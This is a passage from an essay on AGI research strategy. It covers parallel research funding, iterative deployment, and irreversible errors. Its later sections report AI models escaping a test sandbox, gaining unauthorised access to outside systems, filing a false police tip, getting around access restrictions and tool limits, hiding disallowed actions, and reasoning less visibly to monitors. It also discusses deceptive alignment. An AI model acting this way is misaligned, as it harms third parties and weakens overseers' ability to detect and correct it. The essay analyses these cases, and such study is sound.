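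Whether a 46% success rate is good enough depends on whether anyone can check the results. If a project consists of five such tasks, all of which must succeed, an agent with one attempt at each has a 0.46^5, or about 2%, chance of finishing. If a computer can reliably check each attempt and the agent gets four independent attempts per task, its chance of completing a task rises to 1 − 0.54^4, or 91%, and its chance of finishing the project rises to about 64%. Without a check, the extra attempts are useless, because nobody knows which one to keep. Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent that has misunderstood a task will often misunderstand it again, so the real gain would be smaller.

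Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raise this problem in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they do not assume that automated research will end in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and on open-ended work. AI research includes both kinds. A computer can measure whether a change makes training faster, but in 2017 there was no such test for whether predicting product reviews was a better direction than playing games.

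O'Neill draws a similar distinction in the discussion that 张 summarises, first published by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. What he calls automated research has a clear, measurable goal, whereas nobody can specify the goal of open-ended science beforehand. Millidge thinks a self-sustaining research AI would have to repeatedly set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and set the next goal without going off course. He suspects this may be another case of Moravec's paradox, since deciding what to do next comes naturally to people but may be very hard for machines. Schulman thinks deciding what people actually want from AI will be the last part of the work that they hand over.

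The objection has limits, because optimising measurable things can get a long way, as progress in pretraining suggests, and many small verified improvements might add up to an AI that can also handle open-ended questions. Mathematicians used to think that proving a famous conjecture took deep intuition too. But AI could check its proofs, while it may take years before anyone knows whether a research direction works. O'Neill worries that AGI might require a new method that today's systems aren't good enough to invent. The plan would then stall at its first step, and a company that had put everything into it would have no alternative.

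Outsiders cannot easily judge how close the plan is to working. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more independent, and it helped shorten several forecasters' timelines. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to interpret it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

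OpenAI's older five-level scale for AGI doesn't help much either. On the Cheeky Pint podcast, Brockman listed the levels as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and whole organisations, and put AI at the third. By late 2026 AI was producing original mathematics, which sounds like the fourth level, but OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks, which belong to the third.

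A better milestone for March 2028 would test whether an AI can both follow a research direction and choose one. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 2017, give it a fixed budget for experiments, and see whether it moves from game-playing agents to predicting text. A failure would be hard to interpret, because a model trained on so little text might be too weak. But if it succeeded, the AI would have picked the direction before anyone had taken it, which neither OpenAI's three steps nor its four published goals did.

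## Funding several approaches at once

OpenAI concentrated on one family of models because it didn't have enough computing power for two. The alternative is a research portfolio, in which a funder supports several approaches at the same time because nobody knows which will work.

Suppose a funder backs three approaches, each with a 30% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. If the three share a flaw, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance of a success is still 30%, even though the funder has paid for all three.

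Most real portfolios fall between these extremes. Suppose all three approaches work only if an AI can learn everything it needs from text. There is a 50% chance that it can, and if so, each approach has a 60% chance of succeeding. Each approach alone still has a 30% chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 47%. Adding a hundred more approaches based on the same assumption could not raise the total above 50%. Adding a single approach that doesn't depend on it, also with a 30% chance, would raise the total to 63%.

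In the example so far, each approach has had a full budget. If the funder has to split a fixed sum three ways, each approach becomes less likely to work. Three independent approaches are still more likely to produce a success than one fully funded approach with a 30% chance, as long as each has more than about an 11% chance, because 1 − 0.888³ ≈ 0.30. So with a third of the money, each approach must keep slightly more than a third of its original chance.

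### Paying for prototypes

In the 1950s, economists at RAND criticised the US Air Force for trying to specify whole weapon systems before development began. One of them, Nelson, recommended running several projects side by side in the early, cheap stages (*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, 1959). He thought this made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large advance, when nobody knew which design was best, and when a prototype cost little compared with the finished system. The Air Force would then drop projects as its estimates improved.

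Nelson published an example in 1961, which Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reconstructs. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft:

1. It pays for one or more prototypes of different designs. Each costs $10 million and takes 20 months.
2. Test flights show whether each design is good or poor. Any design has a 40% chance of being good.
3. The Air Force develops one good design, if it has one, and drops the rest. This takes another $50 million and 20 months.
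4. If every design is poor, it develops one of them anyway, which takes another $100 million and 50 months.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

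The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average in later development, because it raises the chance of having a good design from 40% to 64%. A third prototype costs more money than it saves, but it also saves about four months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is the best choice.

The last row comes from Scherer, who objects that Nelson never considered trying designs one after another. The Air Force would build one prototype, stop if it was good, and otherwise build the next. This is the cheapest strategy in the table but also the slowest. It beats building two at once unless a month's delay costs more than about half a million dollars, so the case for parallel research depends heavily on how urgent the result is.

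Scherer also calculated how many experiments to fund when each is unlikely to succeed. In the example, each experiment costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of working, and a success is worth $25,000 a year for over two decades. If all the experiments have to run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of at least one success. If the funder can spread them over two years and stop after an early success, the most profitable plan allows for up to 174, which gives an 83% chance. Spreading them over a third and fourth year adds little profit. Running a large first batch, then a second if necessary, gets most of the benefit of both running experiments at the same time and running them in sequence.

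### Which approach to try first

A funder who tries approaches in turn has to choose an order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a simple version of this problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes. Each contains an unknown reward R and costs c to open. The searcher can stop at any time, and keeps only the best reward found so far. Weitzman showed that each box has a single number, z, that determines its priority:

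c = E[max(R − z, 0)]

Here max(R − z, 0) is the amount by which the reward exceeds z, or zero if it doesn't, and E means the average over all possible rewards. So z is the guaranteed reward that would make the searcher indifferent between keeping it and opening the box. The searcher should open the remaining box with the highest z, and stop when the best reward so far is larger than the z of every remaining box.

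Suppose two options each cost 1 to try. Option A has a 50% chance of a reward of 10, option B has a 10% chance of a reward of 50, and each otherwise yields nothing. Both have an average reward of 5, so both have an expected net gain of 4.

- For A, 1 = 0.5 × (10 − z), so z = 8.
- For B, 1 = 0.1 × (50 − z), so z = 40.

The searcher should therefore try the long shot, B, first. If B pays 50, there is no reason to pay for A. If A came first and paid 10, B would still be worth trying. But the order matters much less here than having both options. Starting with B gives an average net gain of 7.6 and starting with A gives 7.5, while trying only one of them gives 4.

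The preference for long shots also depends on their offering a bigger prize. If every option leads to the same reward, Weitzman's formula becomes z = R − c/p, where p is the chance of success, and the searcher should start with the option that has the highest chance of success per dollar. If A and B both paid 50, A would have a z of 48 and the searcher would try it first. An unlikely route to AGI therefore deserves an early trial only if the trial is cheap or the result would be better in some way, such as a system that costs far less to run.

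Weitzman listed many ways in which real research breaks his assumptions. In his model, the searcher knows every probability and cost in advance, opens one box at a time, can't abandon a box halfway, and never discovers a new box. Doval (2017) found in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* that the best order and the stopping rule can both change if the searcher may take a box without opening it. In research, this would mean adopting a method without testing it.

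For AI, the most important assumption is that the rewards are independent. Weitzman thought that, other things being equal, a searcher should start with a box whose reward is closely correlated with the others, because opening it also gives information about them. Funding several correlated approaches gives less protection against failure, since they are more likely to fail together, but early experiments become more informative. For instance, if ten approaches all need an AI to learn continually without forgetting, one good test of that ability could save the cost of nine others.

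Another of his exceptions fits language models rather well. If a project earns a modest income while the search continues, it may be best to start with it, even if the searcher is unlikely to choose it in the end. Someone who agrees with LeCun that language models are a dead end could still accept that companies should build them first to pay for other research.

Weitzman also noted that a version of the formula can include the risk that trying an option causes an accident that wipes out every reward and ends the search. A 10% risk would lower B's z from 40 to about 18, and a risk above about 26% would make B rank below A. The formula counts only the lost rewards, so an accident that also harmed other people would justify more caution than the formula implies.

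### The Manhattan Project

The best-known case of parallel research is the American project to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate, or plutonium, which has to be made in a nuclear reactor. In 1941 a British committee recommended one separation method, gaseous diffusion, and dismissed the others and plutonium. According to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), the Americans in charge couldn't identify a clear front-runner, and in May 1942 they recommended pursuing four methods as fast as possible:

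- Gaseous diffusion pushes uranium gas through barriers with microscopic holes, which lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily.
- A centrifuge spins the gas, so that the heavier molecules move outwards.
- Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more.
- A reactor turns ordinary uranium into plutonium, which chemists can then separate.

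James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, warned that anyone who discarded methods at this stage might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). Events that autumn supported him. The scientific committee considered relying entirely on electromagnetic separation, but Conant dissuaded it. Within weeks, a review panel ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that the electromagnetic method could produce enough uranium to matter. The project's leaders dropped only the centrifuge, after its parts kept failing in trials.

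By mid-1944 the project was having trouble with both uranium and plutonium. None of the uranium plants was enriching uranium enough. Plutonium was becoming available, but it wouldn't work in the planned bomb, which fired one piece of material at another like a gun. Plutonium atoms split spontaneously so often that the bomb would have fizzled before the pieces met. The project overcame these problems by turning to two neglected approaches. A small group at the Los Alamos laboratory had been working on a backup design that used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium, and the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised it around this design in two weeks. For uranium, Oppenheimer suggested thermal diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes between a hot and a cold surface. The government's uranium committee had rejected this method in 1940, but the physicist Philip Abelson had continued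 to develop it for the Navy.

Thermal diffusion could enrich uranium only slightly, so it would have lost a contest against the other methods. But the engineers realised they could use the methods in sequence, with thermal diffusion feeding gaseous diffusion and gaseous diffusion feeding the electromagnetic plant. Lenfle points out that earlier writers on parallel research missed this possibility because they assumed managers choose one winner. The case also shows the risk of dropping losing approaches too thoroughly. The project could revive thermal diffusion quickly only because another organisation had kept working on it after the project dropped it.

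Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists what each plant had cost by the end of 1945:

| Item | Cost at the time |
|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant | $512 million |
| Electromagnetic plant | $478 million |
| Thermal diffusion plant | $16 million |
| Plutonium works at Hanford | $390 million |
| Whole project | $1,890 million |

The cost of duplication depends on which route counts as the spare. The planners could have saved about a fifth of the total by skipping Hanford if they had known that uranium would work, or about half by skipping all three uranium plants if they had known that plutonium would work. Making the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb took all three uranium plants, so they weren't really duplicates by the end. The planners accepted the expense because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first. In Nelson's terms, they placed a very high value on avoiding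 each month of delay.

The Manhattan Project had a single goal, and its commander, General Leslie Groves, had more authority than almost any research manager before or since. He used it to keep several methods going, so central direction doesn't have to mean a single route. The comparison with AGI is weaker in other ways, because physicists already understood in principle in 1942 how a bomb would work, and they could measure how well each plant enriched uranium.

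### Why scientists should disagree

Most research has no director like General Groves, so scientists choose for themselves what to work on. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) argues that this can go wrong even if every scientist is perfectly rational. He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that one method is more promising than another, so they all use it, and they still haven't found the structure. Each chemist has made the best individual choice, but the community would have done better if some had tried the other method.

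Kitcher supposes that a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly extra people help. The first few people add a lot, and later ones add less. If N people are available and only one of the two methods can work, the best number to assign to the better method is:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

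Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.02, and the two methods have ultimate chances of success of 60% and 30%. Under the formula, 67 chemists should use the better method and 33 the worse one. The chance of success is then 59%, compared with 52% if everyone uses the better method. If there are fewer than 35 chemists, all should use the better method.

Kitcher also considers a method that makes little progress until it has a critical mass of people. If the community is too small for two methods to reach critical mass, it should put everyone on the better one. Anyone who wants to split a field's effort therefore has to know whether the first few people to join a method contribute more than the last few.

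Real scientists may choose different approaches for less noble reasons. A chemist who wants to be famous might prefer an unpromising method with few competitors, and Kitcher suggests that such motives can help the community. Stubbornness can help too. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had apparently rigorous proofs that continents couldn't move, but a few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right.

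The philosopher Kevin Zollman used the history of stomach ulcers to show what can happen when no scientists are stubborn enough. By the early 20th century, doctors had some evidence that bacteria caused ulcers and some that acid did. In 1954 a researcher named Palmer examined samples from over 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and convinced nearly everyone to give up on the bacterial theory. Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show these bacteria well. In 1979 Robin Warren saw them with a different stain, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize for showing that the bacteria cause most ulcers. Palmer's study was careful, and it was reasonable for each scientist to believe it.

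In 2010 Zollman published a model of this problem. Each simulated scientist repeatedly chooses between two methods whose success rates are unknown, uses whichever currently looks better, and learns from the results. If everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck with the better method can lead all of them to abandon it, and then nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. If scientists see only some of each other's results, a few keep using the better method for longer, and the others can switch after seeing their later successes. Strong initial opinions have a similar effect. But when Zollman combined strong opinions with limited communication, the scientists never agreed, so he concluded that a community needs diversity only temporarily.

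Both models have met serious criticism. Kitcher's model and a related one share two main assumptions: that scientists know what everyone else is working on, and that they know how likely each method is to succeed. The philosopher Michael Weisberg reports in *Division of Cognitive Labor* that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened these assumptions, the models behaved in qualitatively different ways. In 2017 Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that limiting communication helps in Zollman's model only when the problem is especially hard, for example when the two methods are almost equally good. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* adds that whatever keeps scientists' approaches diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

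These criticisms are mostly about whether self-interest or poor communication will produce the right amount of disagreement. They do less to weaken Kitcher's basic point that the best choice for each scientist may not be the best choice for the field. A funder can act on that point directly by paying some people to work on the second-best idea, without hiding anyone's results.

### What splitting the computing power costs

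The strongest argument for concentration in AI is that splitting the computation for a large training run produces worse models. With Epoch AI's values, the scaling formula predicts a loss of 2.13 for a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens. If a company divides the same computation equally among three models, the predicted loss for each is about 2.20, and there is no simple way to combine them into one model as good as the large one.

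This loss can also be measured in time. At the sixfold yearly gain from better algorithms that Ho and colleagues estimated, a laboratory with a third of the computing power is about seven months behind. That delay could be disastrous for a company in close competition, but it is modest for a society that is deciding how to develop AI over decades and gets two more approaches in return. A company and the public can therefore reasonably disagree about how much to diversify, even if they agree on every probability.

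Greg Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI made its choice because it lacked enough computing power even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. The video generator Sora was "a different branch of the tech tree", so improving it did little for the GPT models. OpenAI kept its image generator because it runs on the GPT design. The company also continued the Sora research for use in robotics, so it still pursues a second approach on a smaller scale.

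Nelson's staged approach avoids much of the loss from splitting resources. A company could run a hundred trials, each a thousandth of the size of its main training run, for a tenth of that run's computation, and then concentrate on the winner. This works if small trials identify the right winner, as prototypes did in Nelson's example. In AI they sometimes don't, and the transformer's advantage would have looked smaller in a small trial. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing each idea at several sizes and checking whether its advantage grows or shrinks. An idea that shows no benefit below a very large size would still be rejected, much like a method in Kitcher's model that needs a critical mass of people.

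### How varied AI research is

Even if every company has good reasons to concentrate, the field can still be diverse as long as companies concentrate on different things. In 2020 Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos analysed the topics of AI papers and found that their variety had stopped growing in the preceding years. Compared with papers from universities, those involving private companies were less varied, more influential and more focused on methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

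Since then companies have become more dominant. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60% the year before. These figures don't measure how much the models' methods differ, so they are only indirect evidence that research has narrowed further. Fletcher and Khan found that leading researchers circulate among a few laboratories, which is a reason to expect further narrowing.

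Several laboratories pursue clearly different methods. LeCun's AMI Labs works on world models, and Sutton's Oak Lab works on continual learning. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue reinforcement learning without relying on human text. Ndea, which François Chollet co-founded in 2025, combines neural networks with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains a few examples. Inception builds language models that start with a rough version of a whole passage and refine it, instead of writing one word after another.

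Some differences between these methods matter more than others. Inception has changed how a model produces text, but its models still learn from text, so it would offer little protection if that turned out not to be enough. Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence would offer more, but both rely on learning from reward, so they are not fully independent bets. Nearly all of these laboratories also use neural networks trained by gradient descent. If Kumar and colleagues are right that such training produces badly organised knowledge, most of these approaches would suffer at once.

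Technically different approaches can also fail together because they rely on the same kind of funding. Many AI laboratories depend on investors who expect AI to become enormously profitable. If those investors lost confidence, small laboratories with unusual methods could close at the same time. The large companies have other income and would be more likely to survive. Public funding that doesn't rise and fall with the market would reduce this shared risk, even if it paid for no new methods.

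### When attempts become cheap

AI is also making some research attempts far cheaper, which changes the economics of running many in parallel. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Because OpenAI could try thousands of problems at once, a success rate of about 9%, which would discourage a mathematician who spends a year on each problem, still produced hundreds of results.

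Under Weitzman's rule, as the cost c of trying an option approaches zero, its z rises towards the largest reward it could yield, so almost any option becomes worth trying. OpenAI didn't need to judge which of the 4,000 problems were ready to be solved, a skill human mathematicians have to develop because they can attempt so few.

Somebody still has to check the results of cheap attempts. According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer could verify. That left around 400 papers for people to read. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error.

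Checking is harder in most sciences than in mathematics. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, later ones such as testing become the bottleneck. The survey answers are scientists' own impressions, but they are what one would expect if ideas had become easier to produce and no easier to test in the laboratory.

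AI research has the same bottleneck. An AI can propose a thousand new training methods in an afternoon and test many of them on small models, but a company can still afford only a few of the largest runs. Many more ideas can therefore enter Nelson's first stage, but his second stage costs as much as before, so the small trials that decide which ideas advance become more important.

A thousand proposals from one model may also be less varied than they look. When AI models replaced Picbreeder's users, they produced less varied images than people had. If the same happened in research, many seemingly separate attempts would be versions of one idea. This was less of a problem for OpenAI's 4,000 problems, because each solution counted as a success whatever happened on the others. Attempts at AGI all share one goal, so if they come from the same model and share its blind spots, their combined chance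 of success could be closer to the 30% of a single approach than to the 66% of three independent ones.

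## Working in short cycles, and errors that cannot be undone

A funder who backs several approaches still has to decide what each team should do next. In iterative research, a team works in short cycles. It makes a small change, observes the result, revises its ideas and uses them to choose the next change. The team therefore needs a direction, but not a list of twelve steps. It keeps each change easy to undo, so a mistake wastes one cycle instead of the whole project.

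### Small steps in politics

Popper, who argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, recommended that governments make changes in small steps. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism*, he contrasted two kinds of reformer. The utopian engineer draws a blueprint of a whole society and rebuilds everything to match it. The piecemeal engineer changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts, and compares the result with what the change was meant to achieve. Popper preferred the piecemeal approach mainly because people learn more from it. If a government changes a hundred things at once and life gets worse, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

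The American political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that officials already worked like this and were right to. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he described how they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, expect only partial success, and try again. Textbooks told them to rank their values, list every possible policy and work out the consequences of each, but he argued that nobody can do this for a complicated problem. In his view, officials can decide, for example, whether to accept slightly more unemployment for a slightly more stable currency without a general theory of how to weigh the two.

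The standard objection is that small steps can stop at a poor result. A walker in fog who only steps uphill will reach the top of the nearest hill, which may be far lower than a mountain across the valley. Yehezkel Dror, another political scientist, argued in 1964 that muddling through is suitable only when current policy is roughly satisfactory and neither the problem nor the available tools change much. AI meets none of these conditions very well. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni suggested in 1967 that officials should take small steps most of the time but occasionally survey much more distant options in rough terms. Lindblom replied in 1979 that a rapid series of small changes can transform a policy faster than a rare large one. He was probably right about speed, but small steps taken quickly can still stop at a poor result.

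### Short cycles at AI companies

OpenAI first tried gradual release with GPT-2 in 2019. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it released four versions between February and November, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and looked for misuse between releases. By November it had found no strong evidence of any. OpenAI later made gradual release its general policy, called "iterative deployment". In March 2025 it explained that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, which people could prepare for only by rehearsing. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

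OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update shows short cycles at their best. The new version, released on 25 April 2025, flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. It had done well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small share of users, although some expert testers had felt it was slightly off. Users complained at once, and on 28 April the company began to restore the old version. OpenAI could correct the error in days because the flattery was visible in ordinary conversations and the previous model was still available.

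Other releases can't be reversed, because once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that define it), anyone can keep a copy. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, so its first gradual release was a series of irreversible steps. It made them safer by starting with the smallest model.

Short cycles have also become more popular in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The long-term goal of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to break models down into understandable components and describe how these produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, and Anthropic increasingly needed to investigate misbehaviour and catch it as it happened. Translating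 a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already runs monitors that use such tools, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) had described a similar turn at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which experiments could show progress.

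The change suits work in short cycles, because the team can check whether a monitor catches a known case of misbehaviour, but nobody could measure how close the team was to explaining a whole network. The risk is that the team settles for nearby improvements and misses a better approach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the outlook for understanding networks directly is much better than researchers had feared. They had lost confidence partly because of InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer contained almost no neurons they could interpret. Cammarata blames weaknesses in that model's design and in the researchers' tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in model size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret.

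Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, two leading teams turned away from the long-term goal when it was closer than they thought. The damage would be limited, because Anthropic still does some basic research of this kind and Goodfire has continued its own. Iteration by one team is much less risky when another team is pursuing a different approach.

### Whether people notice errors in time

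Iteration works only if people notice an error before it does too much damage and can then repair the damage. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents that tested these conditions.

On 21 July OpenAI reported that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that this disclosure prompted the company to search its own records. The company found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

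That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across the missing ones in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

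Anthropic noticed the January incident about seven months late, and only because a competitor had been open about its own failure and an outside evaluator needed files. The larger search is reassuring, but Claude reviewed the transcripts and could have missed misbehaviour that it doesn't recognise as wrong.

The case of the Philadelphia police took less time to discover, but it involved a basic public expectation that AI won't lie to the authorities. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia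 police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police objected to what they called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. No detective spent time on it, but only because the website had marked it as spam.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour and three others: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to evade a tool's limits. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. It briefed the White House, changed its training and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Both changes are sensible, and the company can reverse them if they prove unnecessary.

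How much an 81-day delay matters depends on how fast the damage grows. The damage from a false tip in a spam folder doesn't grow. Damage that grows by 10% a week would triple in 81 days, and damage that doubles every week would increase about 3,000-fold. The companies' detection methods were adequate for the incidents of 2026 because those incidents did little harm, so that record offers little reassurance about more capable systems.

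### When the first failure could be final

Some errors leave nobody in a position to try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put this argument most forcefully in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022). It concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims match what people intend:

1. A sufficiently capable AI with the wrong aims could kill everyone.
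2. People therefore have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system capable of this.
3. Before then, they can test their methods only on systems too weak to do it.
4. Some problems won't appear in weak systems. For example, an AI has a reason to pretend to share people's aims only if it understands that they would otherwise correct it, and a reason to stop pretending only once they can't.
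5. No single group can escape the problem by refusing to build such a system, because the knowledge and the chips are available to others.

Yudkowsky thinks researchers could solve alignment, as they have solved other problems, if they had unlimited retries, and that most of the danger comes from having only one try. He also wrote that a civilisation likely to survive would have had a written plan decades earlier.

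A company can learn from a repairable disaster and improve, but it can never use the information from a final one. Its record will also look perfect until the final disaster happens, even if every release carried the same risk. Suppose that each release of a new model has a 3% chance of causing a disaster. The company would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 releases without one (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). A perfect record over 100 releases therefore can't rule out a 3% risk on the next, even if the next model is just like the others.

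In December 2022 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its alignment plan, although they disagreed with the plan. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. The plans could branch wherever the companies were uncertain, and could leave out sensitive details. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted written plans, even though they didn't expect events to follow them, because writing a plan forces a company to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where other people can find contradictions and notice when an assumption has failed.

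A later proposal from within the effective altruism movement, which funds a good deal of AI safety work, called for a single plan covering the whole field. Its author had asked about thirty people working on AI what the overall plan was and found no consensus. The proposal suggests asking of every project, "If this succeeds completely, will AI be safe?" The answer is often no. For example, a perfect method for controlling AI helps only if every developer uses it, and few people were working on how to get them all to use it. The author compares researchers to a carpenter who spends months on a beautiful door for a building designed without walls. People would keep revising the shared plan and use its worst gaps to decide where to send money and staff. Nobody would have to follow it, so it would not be a master plan in the strict sense.

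Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 that even with only one critical try, researchers can learn beforehand by studying weaker systems that lie, cheat or seek access they shouldn't have, because those failures are survivable. The incidents of 2026 are warning signs of this kind. Lindsey mentions AI systems trying to cover up disallowed actions. This is closer to what Yudkowsky described than anything researchers could study in 2022, and even clumsy attempts are useful evidence about how deception begins.

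A related reply is that AI's abilities grow gradually, so each system is only a little more capable than one that people have already tested. Gradual growth helps only if errors stay as easy to see as before, and there are signs that they are becoming harder to see. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Automated AI research could also make the steps between systems larger.

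The other common reply is that one wrong plan would mislead everyone at once. Everyone following a shared plan would rely on the same premises, and, as with Kitcher's chemists, the most promising method may not deserve everyone's effort. The proposal for a central plan includes a reply to this objection, which is that the plan should call for variety if variety is best. That is a fair answer, since "fund six approaches and compare them in two years" is a real plan. But the field would then need several ideas of what the danger is, as well as several methods of dealing with it.

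Yudkowsky's argument also counts against plans. If people can't rehearse the critical try, any plan for it is untested too, and a plan with many untested steps is unlikely to be right throughout. MIRI accordingly wants to put off the try. Scher, Abecassis and their MIRI colleagues (2025) propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research until development can proceed safely. People could keep using today's safe applications. Stopping is much easier to specify than aligning a superintelligence, but harder to get governments to agree on.

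Because some errors can't be undone, people should settle some things in advance, above all what evidence would make them stop and who has the power to stop them. That isn't a reason to plan the whole course of research in advance, since a researcher who tries a new training method on a small model can recover from being wrong.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research, started a team called Superalignment to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person and have it do most of the remaining work. This required a training method that would work even when people couldn't judge the AI's answers, and ways to check the result. As a final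 test, the team would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them.

In December 2023 the team published an experiment on the first of these problems. People may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves, so the researchers had a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervise GPT-4. They trained GPT-4 on the weaker model's answers, mistakes included, using a method that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answers when they differed from the weaker model's. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at around the level of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which was better than its supervisor but well below its own ability. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

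OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power.

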